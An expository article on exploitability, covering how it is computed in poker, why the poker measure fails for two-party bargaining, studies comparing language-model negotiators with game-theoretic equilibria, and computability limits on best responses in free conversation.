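# Measuring exploitability in open-ended natural-language bargaining

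## What is exploitability, and how is it computed in poker?

Exploitability is a game theory measure of how much a strategy gives up to an opponent who knows it completely and plays to take the most from it. Researchers who write poker programs use it as a worst-case test, because a program can do well against every rival in a tournament and still have a weakness that a better-informed player could exploit. The same concern applies when a language model negotiates a price through ordinary messages, since whoever uses it would like to know how much a well-prepared counterpart could take from the model. Computers can calculate exploitability exactly for some poker games but not for bargaining in free conversation, where researchers use substitutes.

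The agent under test is the *target*, and the party that plays or negotiates against it is the *opponent*. The target's strategy, also called its *policy*, is its complete rule for choosing what to do. This strategy stays fixed during the test, while the opponent adapts.

### A price to agree on

Suppose a seller has an item that cost 40 and a buyer values it at 80, and each knows only its own number. A party's *reservation price* is the worst price it would accept, which is 80 for the buyer and 40 for the seller. Any price between 40 and 80, the *bargaining range*, leaves both better off than no deal. A party's *surplus* is the difference between the deal price and its reservation price. At a price of 55, the seller's surplus is 15 and the buyer's is 25. At 70, they are 30 and 10. The two surpluses always add up to 40, so the price only determines how the parties divide that amount.

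A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the talks fail. In the example both outside options are zero, as they are in most experiments with language-model negotiators. A better outside option moves the reservation price. If the buyer could get an identical item from another shop for 70, it would gain 10 by buying there and would have no reason to pay this seller more than 70. The bargaining range would then be 40 to 70, with a surplus of 30 to divide.

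Game theorists would call this negotiation a game. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) use the word for any formal model of interaction between self-interested parties, including auctions and negotiations as well as card games. The model specifies who moves when, which moves are available, what each player can see and what everyone receives at the end. A *decision point* is a moment when a player must choose, defined by everything that player can see, so situations that differ only in what the other side is hiding count as the same decision point. A strategy assigns a probability to each available move at every decision point.

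### Value, best response and NashConv

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum if nobody takes a fee from the pot. The 80/40 negotiation is not zero-sum, because a deal creates 40 in value and a breakdown creates none.

Write $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player 1 when the players use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $u_2 = -u_1$ for the payoff to player 2. The *game value* is the most that player 1 can guarantee itself against any opponent:

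$$v = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The second equality, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games, means that player 2 can hold player 1 to exactly the amount that player 1 can guarantee. A *best response* to $\pi_1$ is a strategy for player 2 that earns the most against it. The *exploitability* of $\pi_1$ is the distance between the game value and what the strategy earns when it meets a best response:

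$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

In large games nobody knows $v$ in advance, and finding it is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. A way round this is to measure both players' strategies together. *NashConv* adds up what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other stands still. In a zero-sum game the two current payoffs cancel, which leaves

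$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')$$

and the value has dropped out. NashConv is zero exactly when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. Many researchers divide NashConv by the number of players and report the result as exploitability. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a standard software library for games research, uses that convention.

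Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. The game value is zero, because a player who shows heads half the time breaks even against anybody. Suppose the target is the player who wants a match and shows heads 60% of the time. An opponent who knows this shows tails every round and gains an average of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ a round, so the target's exploitability is 0.2. If the opponent's strategy in the measured pair is to show heads half the time, NashConv is also 0.2, and averaging over the two players gives 0.1. Published figures can therefore differ by a factor of two solely because some are divided by the number of players.

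An opponent who shows heads half the time wins nothing from this target in the long run. To win the 0.2, the opponent must know which side the target favors, and an opponent who always shows tails becomes exploitable too.

### Working back from the end of a hand

In poker the opponent cannot see the target's cards, so a best response has to weigh every hand the target might hold. Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck (king, queen and jack), is small enough to work through on paper. Each player puts 1 into the pot and receives one card. The first player bets 1 more or passes. After a bet, the second player calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). After a pass, the second player can also bet or pass. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If both players pass, the higher card wins the pot.

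Suppose the target plays first and always bets a king. With a queen, it passes, then calls two times in three if the opponent bets. With a jack, it bets half the time as a bluff, and otherwise passes and folds if the opponent bets.

Now suppose that the opponent holds the queen and the target has just bet. The target was dealt a king or a jack with probability 1/2 each. It bets all of its kings and half of its jacks, so the chance of a king and a bet is 1/2, and the chance of a jack and a bet is 1/4. Calling loses 2 to a king and wins 2 from a jack, for a total of $-2\times\tfrac12 + 2\times\tfrac14 = -\tfrac12$. Folding loses 1 either way, for a total of $-\tfrac34$. Calling is better, so the computation records a call here and passes $-\tfrac12$ back to the start of the hand. If the target had passed instead, it could only be holding a jack, which has a chance of 1/4, and the opponent would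 win 1. Holding the queen is therefore worth $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = -\tfrac14$ to the opponent.

The same arithmetic gives $\tfrac{19}{12}$ for holding the king and $-1$ for holding the jack. The three cards are equally likely, so the best response earns 1/9 a hand. The second player's game value in Kuhn poker is 1/18, so the target's exploitability is 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18. All of it comes from bluffing too often. If the target bet a third of its jacks and changed nothing else, the best response would earn 1/18 and the exploitability would be zero.

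The same method works in larger games. It holds the target's strategy fixed and tracks the probability that the target has each possible hand and has played it this way so far. It weights the payoffs at each ending by these probabilities, then works backward to the start, choosing the best move at each of the opponent's decision points and summing over the target's moves and the cards still to come. The result is the value of the best response.

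The analyst can choose between calling and folding only with a complete list of moves, and can work backwards only if the game ends after a bounded number of them. Every ending needs a known payoff, like the 2 and the 1 above. The weights 1/2 and 1/4 came from the target's strategy, so the analyst also needs the target's probability for every move, with every hand, at every decision point an opponent might steer the game to, including positions the target never meets in ordinary play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that the list of things the other side might be hiding is short enough to fit in a computer's memory. Poker easily meets this condition because a player's two private cards in Texas hold'em can come in 1,326 combinations.

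### Limit hold'em

Researchers first computed exploitability at full scale in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which bets have a fixed size and each of the four rounds allows only a few. Johanson (2013) counted $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points and $3.16 \times 10^{17}$ game states in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*. The second number is larger because it distinguishes the cards that the acting player cannot see. The simplest method visits every state once. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) used a somewhat higher count of states and estimated that a machine examining three billion of them a second would need ten years for one strategy.

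They cut this to about a day with four changes, none of which makes the answer less exact. The largest saving came from going through only what both players can see, the bets and the shared cards, while tracking all 1,326 of the target's possible hands in one list. All of the opponent's possible hands can use that list, so the program doesn't have to look up the same probabilities repeatedly. The team estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. At the end of a hand, the program sorts the possible hands by strength and goes through them once, which is 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair. Merging deals that differ only in which suit is which made the tree 21.5 times smaller, but this is valid only if the target plays such deals identically. The remaining work was split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take 76 days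 on one processor or a little over a day on 72.

The table below gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The entry for a player who always folds is easy to check, because that player loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 thousandths. The other figures needed the full computation, and the last is the result that Bowling and colleagues reported four years later.

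| Strategy in heads-up limit hold'em | Exploitability (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
|---|---|
| Always raise | 3,697.69 |
| Call or raise at random, half each | 2,406.55 |
| Always call | 1,163.48 |
| Always fold | 750 |
| Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition | 135 to 422 |
| Essentially solved strategy, 2015 | 0.986 |

Professionals have a rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 of these units per hand. Every 2010 program could therefore lose far more than that, at least to an opponent who had its full strategy. Nobody could have seen this from the matches. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300. Four others finished within 10 units of breaking even against it, and their exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 399. PULPO, the most exploitable of the four, won a separate event that rewarded taking the most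 from the whole field. Among these programs, results against actual opponents were only loosely related to losses against the worst possible opponent.

Johanson and colleagues also found that measuring exploitability in a simplified game can be misleading. Programs of that period solved a smaller version of hold'em, which grouped similar hands together, and then played the resulting strategy in the real game. As the solving algorithm ran, the strategy's exploitability kept falling in the small game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily because the strategy was overfitting to the simplified game.

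Bowling and colleagues dropped the simplification and ran an improved algorithm on the full game. This took a cluster of 200 computers 68.5 days, or about 900 years of work for a single processor core. They then used the 2011 method to measure the exploitability of the resulting strategy, which was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or just under one cent when the big blind is 10 dollars.

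"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially" solved in a statistical sense. A person who played the perfect counter-strategy without a mistake for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even over that many hands, chance can outweigh an average edge of roughly one thousandth of a big blind per hand. The computed strategy loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, so the perfect opponent would still have at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing the lifetime behind.

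The calculation also bounded the game value. The dealer's strategy guarantees the dealer at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the other seat's strategy limits any dealer to at most 89.7. The gap of about 2 between these bounds is the NashConv of the two strategies, and half of it is their exploitability, 0.986.

### What a low figure guarantees

No opponent can win more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average from the 2015 strategy if the two players alternate as dealer. The bound holds even against an opponent who has memorised the strategy or uses a method nobody has invented yet, because the computation took the maximum over every strategy the rules permit. It does not limit losses in a single evening, which depend on luck, and it does not cover opponents who cheat by looking at hidden cards.

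Low exploitability does not guarantee large winnings. In matching pennies, flipping a fair coin has an exploitability of zero, but it wins nothing on average against a player who shows heads 60% of the time. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that if a player has zero exploitability and takes each seat half the time, no opponent can do better than tie on average. They also observe, without offering it as a theorem, that in complex games even low positive exploitability tends to go with reliable winning in practice.

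### Where exact computation stops

Timbers and colleagues describe using this method on limit hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, as barely feasible. No-limit hold'em has the same cards and the same four rounds, but players may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to all they have left. For the version used in the annual computer competition, where each player starts a hand with 20,000 dollars, Johanson counted $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ decision points, or about $2.8 \times 10^{160}$ after merging equivalent deals. Nearly all of the increase comes from bet sizes, and most of the differences between them are trivial. Johanson doubted that a program gains much from distinguishing a bet of 99 dollars from one of 101, but computing an exact best response requires treating them as separate moves, each with its own continuation.

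Researchers who want exact figures therefore use smaller games. Johanson proposed a no-limit game with two rounds, a 20-card deck and 20 dollars per player, so that researchers studying bet sizes could measure exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues released code that computes exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for each of five games with 6 to 27 million decision points, including a version of liar's dice and forms of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Exact exploitability is still used for finite games of this kind. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports it because results against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle play. For full no-limit hold'em, researchers search for or train a strong opponent and report how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

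## Why does the poker measure fail when two parties bargain?

Exploitability in no-limit hold'em is a definite number, but computing it exactly takes too much computing power. In bargaining, the definition itself fails, even without natural language. Suppose the buyer and seller in the 80/40 example can only name prices, accept or walk away, and the researcher knows every payoff. With the seller as the target and the buyer as the opponent, the poker formula still gives no useful answer.

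### The buyer who gains most and the buyer who hurts most

For a target with policy $\pi$ and an opponent with strategy $\sigma$, two quantities could express the worst case:

$$G(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u_{\text{opponent}}(\pi,\sigma) \qquad\qquad H(\pi) = \min_{\sigma} u_{\text{target}}(\pi,\sigma)$$

$G$ is the most an opponent can gain, and $H$ is the least the target can end up with. Poker is zero-sum, so $G = -H$ and one search finds both. Bargaining "may also be regarded as a nonzero-sum two-person game", as Nash wrote in *The Bargaining Problem*, so $G$ can differ from $-H$.

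Suppose the seller opens at 70 and accepts any offer of 55 or more. A buyer who knows this offers 55 and gains 25, which leaves the seller with 15. A buyer who wants to hurt the seller refuses every price, giving up 25 to cost the seller 15. A firm that deals with profit-seeking customers would want to know $G$. If a competitor might pretend to negotiate just to stall its sales, $H$ matters too.

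Even the opponent's best response may not determine the target's payoff. Suppose the target is a seller who accepts nothing below 80. The buyer gains zero by paying 80 and zero by leaving, so both are best responses, but the seller gains 40 if the buyer pays and nothing if the buyer leaves. Such ties don't matter in poker because the target loses what the opponent wins.

### A guarantee of nothing

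The poker formula compares a strategy with what a player can guarantee. In bargaining, any opponent can refuse to deal, so no seller can guarantee more than its outside option, which is zero here. Every seller that never sells below cost therefore has zero exploitability. A seller that accepts 41 from anyone and a seller that never sells at all both get a perfect score.

Using $G$ instead does not solve the problem, since an opponent gains nothing from an agent that never trades. A poker player who folds every hand still loses the compulsory blinds, but a seller who refuses every offer loses only the profit it could have made, which neither quantity includes.

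The floor of zero does catch one fault, selling at a loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts and instructed them to reject any contract that would lose money. The three weakest models took part in loss-making agreements in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the three mid-tier models and 0.0% for the three strongest. But these were ordinary negotiations, so a rate of zero does not rule out an opponent who could talk a strong model into a loss.

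### Every split is an equilibrium

Another candidate for the missing game value is whatever two rational parties would agree on. Poker has a game value because all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs. Nash (1950) observed this in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* and added that it need not hold in general.

The poker measure, NashConv, fails in the *demand game*, a simple model of bargaining that Nash analysed in 1953. The buyer and the seller each write down how much of the surplus of 40 they want, without seeing the other's number. If the two demands add up to 40 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The buyer's best reply is 20 if the seller demands 20, and 1 if the seller demands 39. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 40 is therefore an equilibrium, with prices from 40 to 80. It is also an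 equilibrium for both sides to demand the whole 40 and get nothing, since neither can gain by asking for less. NashConv is zero in all these cases, so it can show that two agents have reached an equilibrium, but not whether one of them got a poor price.

Nash knew that the game had many equilibria and proposed a way to choose among them. He smoothed the game so that demands totalling slightly more than 40 still had some chance of success, then let the smoothing shrink. The equilibrium that survives gives each side 20. This result depends on Nash's smoothing treating the two players alike, though economists long read it as a special kind of stability in the equal split. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) repeats the procedure with smoothing that penalises excess demands less for one player than for the other, and each unequal split then survives under its own version.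 If the seller's weight is three quarters, for example, the seller ends up with 30 and the price is 70.

The price also depends on the rules. In a one-shot ultimatum, the seller names a price and the buyer can only accept or refuse. A buyer who cares only about its own payoff accepts 79, since a gain of 1 is better than nothing. If the buyer makes the ultimatum, the price is 41. People have rejected low offers in this game since Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran it as an experiment in 1982. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that several studies have found that language models also reject low offers unless instructed to act as pure maximisers. Refusing low offers protects the buyer. If it refuses every price above 60, a seller who knows this can gain at most 20, compared with 39 from a buyer who accepts any profitable price.

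Economists often cite Ariel Rubinstein's model because it does produce a single price. The parties take turns making offers, and delay is costly: each round multiplies a party's payoff by its *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient parties. Let $x$ be the seller's share of the surplus when the seller proposes, and $y$ the buyer's share when the buyer proposes. A proposer offers the other side exactly what waiting a round would be worth to it, so $1-x = \delta_b y$ and $1-y = \delta_s x$. Solving the two equations gives

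$$x = \frac{1-\delta_b}{1-\delta_s\delta_b}$$

If the seller goes first and both discount factors are 0.9, the price is about 61. It rises to 76 if the buyer's factor drops to 0.5, and falls to 47 if the seller's drops to 0.5 instead. In all three cases, the most the buyer will pay is 80 and the least the seller will accept is 40.

The result also depends on the form the cost of delay takes. Rubinstein (1982) proved in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* that if each round costs each party a fixed sum, a first mover with the lower cost takes everything, however small the difference. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, assumes that tougher bargaining makes a breakdown more likely, and gets an even split because the party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less incentive to be tough. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the parties' income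 during a disagreement depends on a game that they play in the meantime. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria again, some with long delays even though both players are fully informed and fully rational. A researcher who wants a game value for bargaining has to choose among these models, and the same agent would be judged differently under each.

### Holding out

The table compares four sellers, each with a cost of 40. The best-responding buyer knows the seller's policy and offers the lowest price that seller will accept.

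| Seller's policy | Gain of the best-responding buyer | Seller's gain from that buyer | Seller's gain from a buyer who refuses every deal | Seller's gain from a buyer who offers 60 and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 41 or more | 39 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts 60 or more | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts 79 or more | 1 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Never sells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by the buyer's gain, the seller that holds out for 79 is far less exploitable than the one that holds out for 60. It also earns the most from a buyer that adapts. The test keeps the target's policy fixed, and in bargaining the side that cannot concede has an advantage. If the buyer has the same kind of policy and refuses to pay more than 41, each agent is almost unexploitable when tested alone, but the two never trade with each other.

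Tough bargaining backfires more often against some opponents than others. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player trading games. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that were frequently rejected, but they still took the most surplus. The language models tended to make conservative proposals.

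Deadlock can also arise without greed. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two possible agreements. One gives the players 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 each, and both get nothing if they choose differently. An agent that maximises the total picks the first agreement, and an agent that looks after the worse-off player picks the second. Both principles are reasonable, but two agents that each insist on their own get zero. In experiments, learning algorithms that kept to a single principle failed to cooperate in games of this type, and agents that could switch between principles did much better. Stastny and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a basic trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation. An agent that will accept several kinds of agreement can reach a deal with more counterparts, but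 any of them can hold out for the kind that favours itself.

A researcher can avoid rewarding deadlock by specifying the opponents in advance and measuring *regret*, which is how much worse an agent does than it would have done with the best alternative on a stated list. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues do this for a fixed set of language-model agents in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*.

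### Numbers that only one side knows

So far, both parties have known that the numbers are 80 and 40. In most real negotiations, each side knows only its own number. In poker, the deck determines the probability of every hidden hand. A negotiation has no equivalent, so the researcher has to supply the probabilities of the hidden numbers.

A seller's result against a best-responding buyer depends on what the buyer believes about the seller's cost. Suppose the seller accepts any offer at least 5 above its cost, and the buyer, who values the item at 80, thinks the cost is either 40 or 60. If the buyer thinks the two are equally likely, offering 45 succeeds half the time and earns 17.5 on average, while offering 65 always succeeds and earns 15, so the best response is 45. If the buyer thinks the chance of a cost of 60 is 70%, offering 45 earns only 10.5 on average, so the best response is 65.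 A seller whose cost is 40 makes 5 in the first case and 25 in the second, with the same policy.

The equilibrium moves too. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in 1983 in which the buyer and the seller submit sealed prices at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose both reservation prices are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $L$, and both parties know this. A seller who asks for slightly more gains half the increase in every deal that still happens but loses the deals with buyers who bid just below. Balancing these effects on both sides gives an equilibrium in which a seller with cost $c$ and a buyer with value $v$ name

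$$\text{ask} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}L \qquad\qquad \text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}L$$

With $L = 100$, the seller in the example asks for 51.67, the buyer bids 61.67, and they trade at 56.67. With $L = 200$, the seller asks for 76.67, the buyer bids 70, and there is no deal. Even with fixed beliefs, there is more than one equilibrium. If each side names 60 whenever it would gain from trading at 60, and otherwise names a price that rules out a deal, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The same is true of any other single price.

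The full 40 cannot serve as the standard either. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the possible reservation prices overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if it gives nobody a reason to misstate their reservation price and uses no outside money. Even perfect bargainers will therefore miss some deals, so a missed deal is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

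### Equilibrium as a yardstick

Several teams have nonetheless computed a theoretical solution and compared language models with it. An early attempt, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), put two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on opposite sides of a sale. The copies took turns and could only make an offer, accept, reject or declare the talks over.

In the first experiment, neither copy knew anything about the other's reservation price. The team ran ten conversations for each of 100 combinations of value and cost. The copies traded in about 91.8% of the cases where the value exceeded the cost, and the price differed from the midpoint between value and cost by 8.7% of the gap on average. The team did not compare these results directly with theory because the set-up was "not associated with a well-defined game".

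In the second experiment both copies knew both numbers, so Rubinstein's formula applied. For large enough gaps, the seller's share stayed roughly constant, as the formula predicts. It was about 78% when the prompts described the agents as busy and eager to close, and about 63% when they described them as patient. The prompts contained no discount factors, so Deng and colleagues used the formula to calculate them from the prices, getting 0.28 for the hurried agents and 0.59 for the patient ones. But some discount factor will fit any constant seller's share between a half and the whole. An exploitability measure should distinguish an impatient buyer from one that is simply easy to push, and this procedure can't.

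In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used the *Nash bargaining solution* as their reference point. This is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which in a simple price negotiation is the midpoint between their reservation prices. The researchers tested five models on ten cheap goods such as rice and soap, with up to six rounds of simultaneous offers and free messages. When both agents knew both reservation prices, every model's average price differed from the midpoint by at most 7% of the surplus. When only one agent knew both, game theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the surplus, but the uninformed agent did better in all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a seller who knew both prices, kept 28.7% of the surplus, while an uninformed copy of itself took 70.1% and the rest was lost to failed deals. The uninformed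 agent tended to open with an extreme price, and the informed agent conceded toward it.

That result is evidence about exploitability. An actual opponent took 70.1% on average, so the best possible opponent in the same set-up could take at least as much. This inference doesn't depend on the midpoint and would hold even if nobody had computed a solution.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games, all chosen because their equilibria have exact formulas. It compares the models' play with the equilibrium and also puts them up against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes. The tests against adversarial opponents bear more directly on exploitability than the comparison with equilibrium, because departing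 from equilibrium harms an agent only when someone else takes advantage of it. In a typical public goods game, for example, the equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, but a group that contributes ends up richer.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives an example of a profitable departure from equilibrium, using a bidding game whose equilibrium bids are wastefully high. The prompts suggested that agents bid low to signal cooperation, match an opponent's low bid and punish an opponent who exploited them. Over ten-round runs, the agents lowered their bids together until they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, well above what they would have earned at equilibrium.

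Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a bargainer either. Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff only against the partner's strategy from the same equilibrium. For example, demanding 20 of the 40 in Nash's demand game is an equilibrium strategy, but a seller who does so gets 20 if the buyer also demands 20 and nothing if the buyer demands 21.

Liang and Xu's supply-chain study is the most thorough test of the equilibrium approach. A seller with a production cost of 30 per unit negotiates a quantity and a total payment with a buyer who resells at 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The parties have up to ten rounds, and each knows both discount factors. The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which every move is a best choice given the player's beliefs,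 and the beliefs follow from the strategies wherever the strategies determine them. Liang and Xu compared nine models with this equilibrium across 9,840 negotiations, including variations on the basic design.

The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the main negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75), which put them further from the equilibrium, but they captured more of the surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) had already called it naive to expect better reasoning to bring language models to stable equilibrium play. The models also divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium does. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but the models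 playing buyer got 40.2%. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium share was 91% and the models got 70.9%.

In matches between the three companies' strongest models, Gemini-3-Pro was the furthest from equilibrium. As a buyer, it took 21.5 percentage points more than its equilibrium share, compared with 15.0 for Qwen3-Max and 9.5 for GPT-5.2. It also took the most from its opponents, with 66.7% of the surplus as buyer and 47.9% as seller, and its opening offers claimed between 82% and 92%. Treating distance from equilibrium as weakness would therefore rank the most successful bargainer last. Gemini-3-Pro's large gains don't show that it is hard to exploit either, because none of its opponents was searching for its weaknesses.

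The equilibrium benchmark also depends on choices that Liang and Xu disclose. They had to derive the equilibrium for negotiations that the buyer opens, and they don't claim that it is the only one. When they removed discounting from the prompts, the equilibrium division was no longer defined, so they compared the raw shares with those from an earlier treatment. They also paired an impatient buyer with a patient seller and varied the seller's stated belief that demand was high. As that belief rose from 30% to 70%, the buyer's average share fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. The OpenAI and Google models accounted for the fall, while Qwen buyers kept around 70% throughout.

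### Outcomes without a price

All of this assumes that someone can write down what each outcome is worth. That is easy when the only issue is price. Suppose the buyer also cares about the delivery date. One opponent gets the seller to agree to a price of 62 with next-day delivery, and another gets 55 with delivery in a month. If rushing the order costs the seller 3, it gains 19 from the first deal and 15 from the second, so the second opponent exploited it more. If rushing costs 10, the gains are 12 and 15, so the first opponent exploited it more. The seller could at least look up this cost in its accounts.

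Negotiation exercises with several issues usually give each party a score sheet, with points for every option on every issue and a minimum total below which the party should walk away. A researcher can then search for the opponent that earns the most points or leaves the target with the fewest. But if an agent gives away something its client cares about that isn't on the sheet, the measured loss from that concession is zero.

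When two communities negotiate over a shared burial ground and the language of instruction in a school, they have no score sheet that assigns a value to each settlement. Each side may be able to rank the settlements, but calculating a best response means averaging over uncertain outcomes, which requires knowing how much better one settlement is than another. It also requires a score for what happens if the talks fail, which the parties may disagree about. Even members of the same community may not agree on any of these numbers.

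Comparing one side's gain with the other's loss also depends on the units. In the game from Stastny and colleagues, the payoffs of 4 and 1 have a higher total than 2 and 2. Multiplying the second player's points by five leaves that player's preferences the same, but the totals become 9 and 12, so the other agreement looks better. Rescaling doesn't change the Nash bargaining solution, because it multiplies every product of the two sides' gains by the same factor. But applying the solution still requires points for each side, and in a dispute over values somebody has to assign them.

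## Does a best response exist when the moves are sentences?

Suppose the researcher fixes the score for every outcome and the odds of every hidden number, then lets the parties write freely. The target is still a seller with a cost of 40, and the buyer still values the item at 80. A best response to this seller may exist even if no program can play it. If a program could find it in principle, the search may take longer than the universe has existed. If an evaluator can only hold conversations with the seller, any practical number of them may miss the one that reveals how to exploit it.

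### With a cap on messages and without one

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the buyer may send five messages of 200 tokens each, the number of different things the buyer could write is

$$(10^5)^{5\times 200} = 10^{5000}$$

A best response exists whenever the number and length of messages are both capped, because the buyer then has a finite list of strategies. The target's policy gives each reply a fixed probability, so each strategy has a definite average gain, and at least one must earn at least as much as every other. The game can be very large and still be finite. The no-limit hold'em game that Johanson measured has about $10^{161}$ decision points, and the full bargaining game, counting the seller's possible replies, is larger still.

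Without a cap on the number of messages, a best response may not exist. If the seller never sells below cost, the buyer can't gain more than 40, so there is a *least upper bound*, the smallest number that no strategy exceeds. But strategies may only approach it without reaching it. Suppose the seller starts by insisting on 60. Each time the buyer sends a message without naming a price, there is a one-in-two chance that the seller silently becomes willing to accept 41 from then on. The buyer may make only one offer. A buyer who sends $k$ such messages and then offers 41 gains $39(1-2^{-k})$ on average. Sending one more message before the offer always raises this average, but a buyer who never makes an offer gains nothing. The least upper bound is therefore 39, and no strategy reaches it.

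Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* gives a similar example in infinitely repeated matching pennies, where no best response exists against a small machine that sometimes flips coins. For every $k$, some opponent averages $1-2^{-k}$ per round against the machine, but no opponent averages 1.

When no exact best response exists, evaluators can allow a margin. An *ε-best response* is a strategy that earns within ε of the least upper bound on what any strategy can earn, and one exists for every positive ε. With a margin of 0.1, nine idle messages are enough against the wavering seller. A cap on the number of messages restores an exact best response, but the gain then depends on the cap. A buyer limited to five messages can send four idle ones and gain 36.56 on average, while a buyer limited to ten can gain 38.92. An exploitability figure for a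 conversational agent is therefore incomplete without the limits on turns and message length.

### Programs that no program can answer perfectly

A strategy is *computable* if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can take any history of play and always output the next move. In the 1990s, several researchers found computable strategies that have best responses, none of them computable. Knoblauch (1994) published the first example in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

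In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Fortnow and Whang's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The players repeat the game forever and care about their long-run average payoff. Fortnow and Whang strengthened Knoblauch's result with a strategy that runs quickly and to which no program is a best response.

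Their target works from a numbered list of all possible programs. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last, and assigns each phase a program from the list, an earlier round and a number of steps. It then runs that program on the history before that round. If the program outputs the opponent's move in that round after exactly that many steps, the target defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates. Every combination gets a phase, so the target repeatedly punishes any opponent that is itself a program. Each phase is about as long as all the earlier phases combined, so each punishment pulls the opponent's average payoff down to at most about $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$.

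An opponent can avoid punishment by making, in each tested round, a move that the program under test would not have made. The tested rounds become so rare that the opponent's average payoff approaches 4. But choosing those moves requires knowing whether each program would ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. A best response therefore exists, but every computable opponent averages at least 1.5 less.

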